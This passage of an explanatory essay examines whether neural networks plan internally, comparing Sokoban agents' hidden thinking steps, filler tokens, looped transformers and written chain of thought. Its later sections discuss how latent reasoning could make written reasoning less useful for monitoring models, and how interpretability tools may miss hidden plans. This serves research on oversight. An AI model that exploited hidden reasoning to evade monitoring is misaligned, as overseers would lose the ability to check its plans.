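The results without written reasoning are mixed. Astra follows long chains of lookups without error, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports only a small gain on sudoku, from 25% for GPT-5.5 to 31% for Astra. On KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic clues, the score rose from 3% to 15%. These puzzles usually require either trial and error or a long series of deductions, so the low scores could come from weakness at either one, but they suggest that Astra cannot search reliably without writing anything down.

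The forecast was about scale alone, so these results don't test it exactly. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that *much* larger models might learn to search, and they suggest that training on progressively harder problems or using looped transformers might also help. Developers have since changed both the size of their models and how they train them, and Astra is reportedly looped. The forecast could still be true of ordinary transformers that differ only in size, but it is a poor guide to what frontier models can do.

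Comparisons with and without written reasoning also need care, because a model may write out its reasoning even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. When they told 29 open-weight models not to show their working, the models still answered at length about a third of the time. For the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, written reasoning appeared to add 2.7 points when they only asked for a direct answer, but 16.0 points when they forced one.

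Limiting the length of the answer doesn't fully solve the problem. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) uses a 32-token limit for some tests and notes that a model could still run 32 forward passes. The star-graph experiments are stricter, since the model has to name a single node. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models. The group that tested Astra set its reasoning effort to low, told it to answer from recall, and checked that the reported number of reasoning tokens was zero.

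### Are thinking steps like a chain of thought?

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the Sokoban agent's thinking steps to a person taking time before a chess move and to a language model reasoning step by step. They also see a parallel in training, since their agent learned to gain time by walking in circles, and reinforcement learning has similarly taught language models to use extra computation before they answer.

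Extra computation helps both small planners and frontier models avoid committing too early, and both can learn from rewards to use it. The analogy does not hold for what the network carries from one step to the next.

The Sokoban network's memory has 64 numbers for each square in each of its three layers, or 19,200 numbers for a 10×10 board. A thinking step updates all of them without producing any output. A language model writes by choosing one token at a time from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer, though later tokens can also attend to earlier activations.

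Written reasoning has advantages over the Sokoban network's fixed-size memory. A chain of thought grows with every token, so a model can list the dead ends it has tried and consult the list later, as depth-first search requires. People can also read the list, though it may not be a complete record of the model's reasoning.

Filler tokens helped GPT-6 Astra on one test and hurt it on another, although they might seem a closer match for thinking steps because they give the model extra computation without it writing anything informative. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score on competition maths by 12.4 points, from 77.1%. Adding the numbers from 1 to 10 lowered its score by 14.2 points on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers.

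But filler adds parallel computation, not sequential steps, so *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that it cannot raise the limit on what a model can do in one forward pass. The maths result is compatible with this argument, since a model may be well below its limit. Each Sokoban thinking step, by contrast, adds nine sequential layers of computation, so six steps add 54.

| Source of extra computation | What the network carries forward | More steps in sequence? | Can people read it? |
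|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking step in Sokoban | Its whole memory | Yes | Only by examining the activations |
| Filler token | Activations, but no text of its own choosing | No | The text is readable but uninformative |
| Written reasoning | The chosen token, along with earlier activations | Yes | Yes |
| Extra pass through a looped transformer's layers | Activations | Yes | Only by examining the activations |

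The closest match for a thinking step is therefore an extra pass through the layers of a looped transformer. This matters for monitoring, since Redwood Research warns that some architectural changes could make written reasoning much less useful for overseeing models, and has proposed that AI companies disclose how much latent reasoning their designs may allow. The Sokoban agent shows that a network can learn to improve a plan over many such hidden passes, but it provides little evidence about whether a model that reasons in writing also has a hidden plan.

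### Will the same tools expose plans in frontier models?

Probes and interventions have worked on networks as different as a recurrent Sokoban agent and a chess transformer, and researchers have used sparse features to find a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Applying these tools on a larger scale might expose longer plans in frontier models.

In Sokoban, however, the researchers knew roughly what to look for and where. They could inspect all 96 channels by hand, whereas the study of Haiku used 30 million features. It is also much harder to say what a plan for a week of programming would look like. The model might represent a list of files, a test it has to pass, or only a rough idea of the next stage, and it might do so at any token.

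Taufeeque and colleagues found that, even in the small network, the earlier Sokoban probes relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan. They could recognize the mistake because they had identified the channels that carry the plan. Finding such channels is far harder in a frontier model.

The tools for language models have further weaknesses. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features for a planned word such as "accountant" seem to represent the word in general, not specifically a plan to write it, so finding such a feature active is not enough to show planning. Their method for tracing circuits also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it shows how features affect one another but not what determines which earlier tokens the model attends to.

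This could be a serious gap, because transformers that find paths, such as the tree-climbing one, do much of their computation through attention. A method that takes attention as given could reveal the result of that computation without showing how the model reached it.

If researchers used these tools on a frontier model and found no search, that would be weak evidence that the model doesn't search. Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models grow. The standard of proof transfers better than the tools, because researchers can still test a supposed plan in a large model by intervening on it.

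### Why small planners are still useful

People who value small models can accept nearly all of these objections, because they can use a small network to find out what to test in a frontier model even if the frontier model doesn't work like a Sokoban agent. Saparov and colleagues propose that language models might use something like path merging in general reasoning, so that the representation of each fact would indicate which other facts follow from it. Researchers could check whether a language model's activations at a premise already contain information about its distant consequences, and whether changing those activations changes the conclusion.

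Researchers can also use small networks to learn how far to trust a tool. In the Bayesian example, the test's value depended entirely on an invented hit rate of 0.6 and an invented false alarm rate of 0.1. Researchers can't measure the real rates on frontier models, because they don't know which of those models search. They can measure them on small networks whose algorithms they already understand. If the test detected search in only 20% of the networks that search, and still gave a false alarm in 10% of those that don't, a positive result would raise a 30% belief to just 46%.

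These figures are probably optimistic, because a test that does well on small networks may do worse on large ones. But there is little reason to trust a test on a frontier model if it can't find a known plan in a small network. Taufeeque and colleagues released their network as a "model organism", a simple system for studying learned planning, and hope it will help researchers work out what goals a network has. Jenner and colleagues suggest Leela as a possible test bed for the risks of learned optimization.

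Finally, researchers control every part of a small network's training. Bush and colleagues call for more work on how a network's design and its environment affect whether planning emerges. Researchers could train Sokoban agents that also have to predict text, or agents with a notepad they can write on and read back. If the plan then appeared on the notepad instead of in the activations, that would be direct evidence that being able to write reduces internal planning, at least in a small network.
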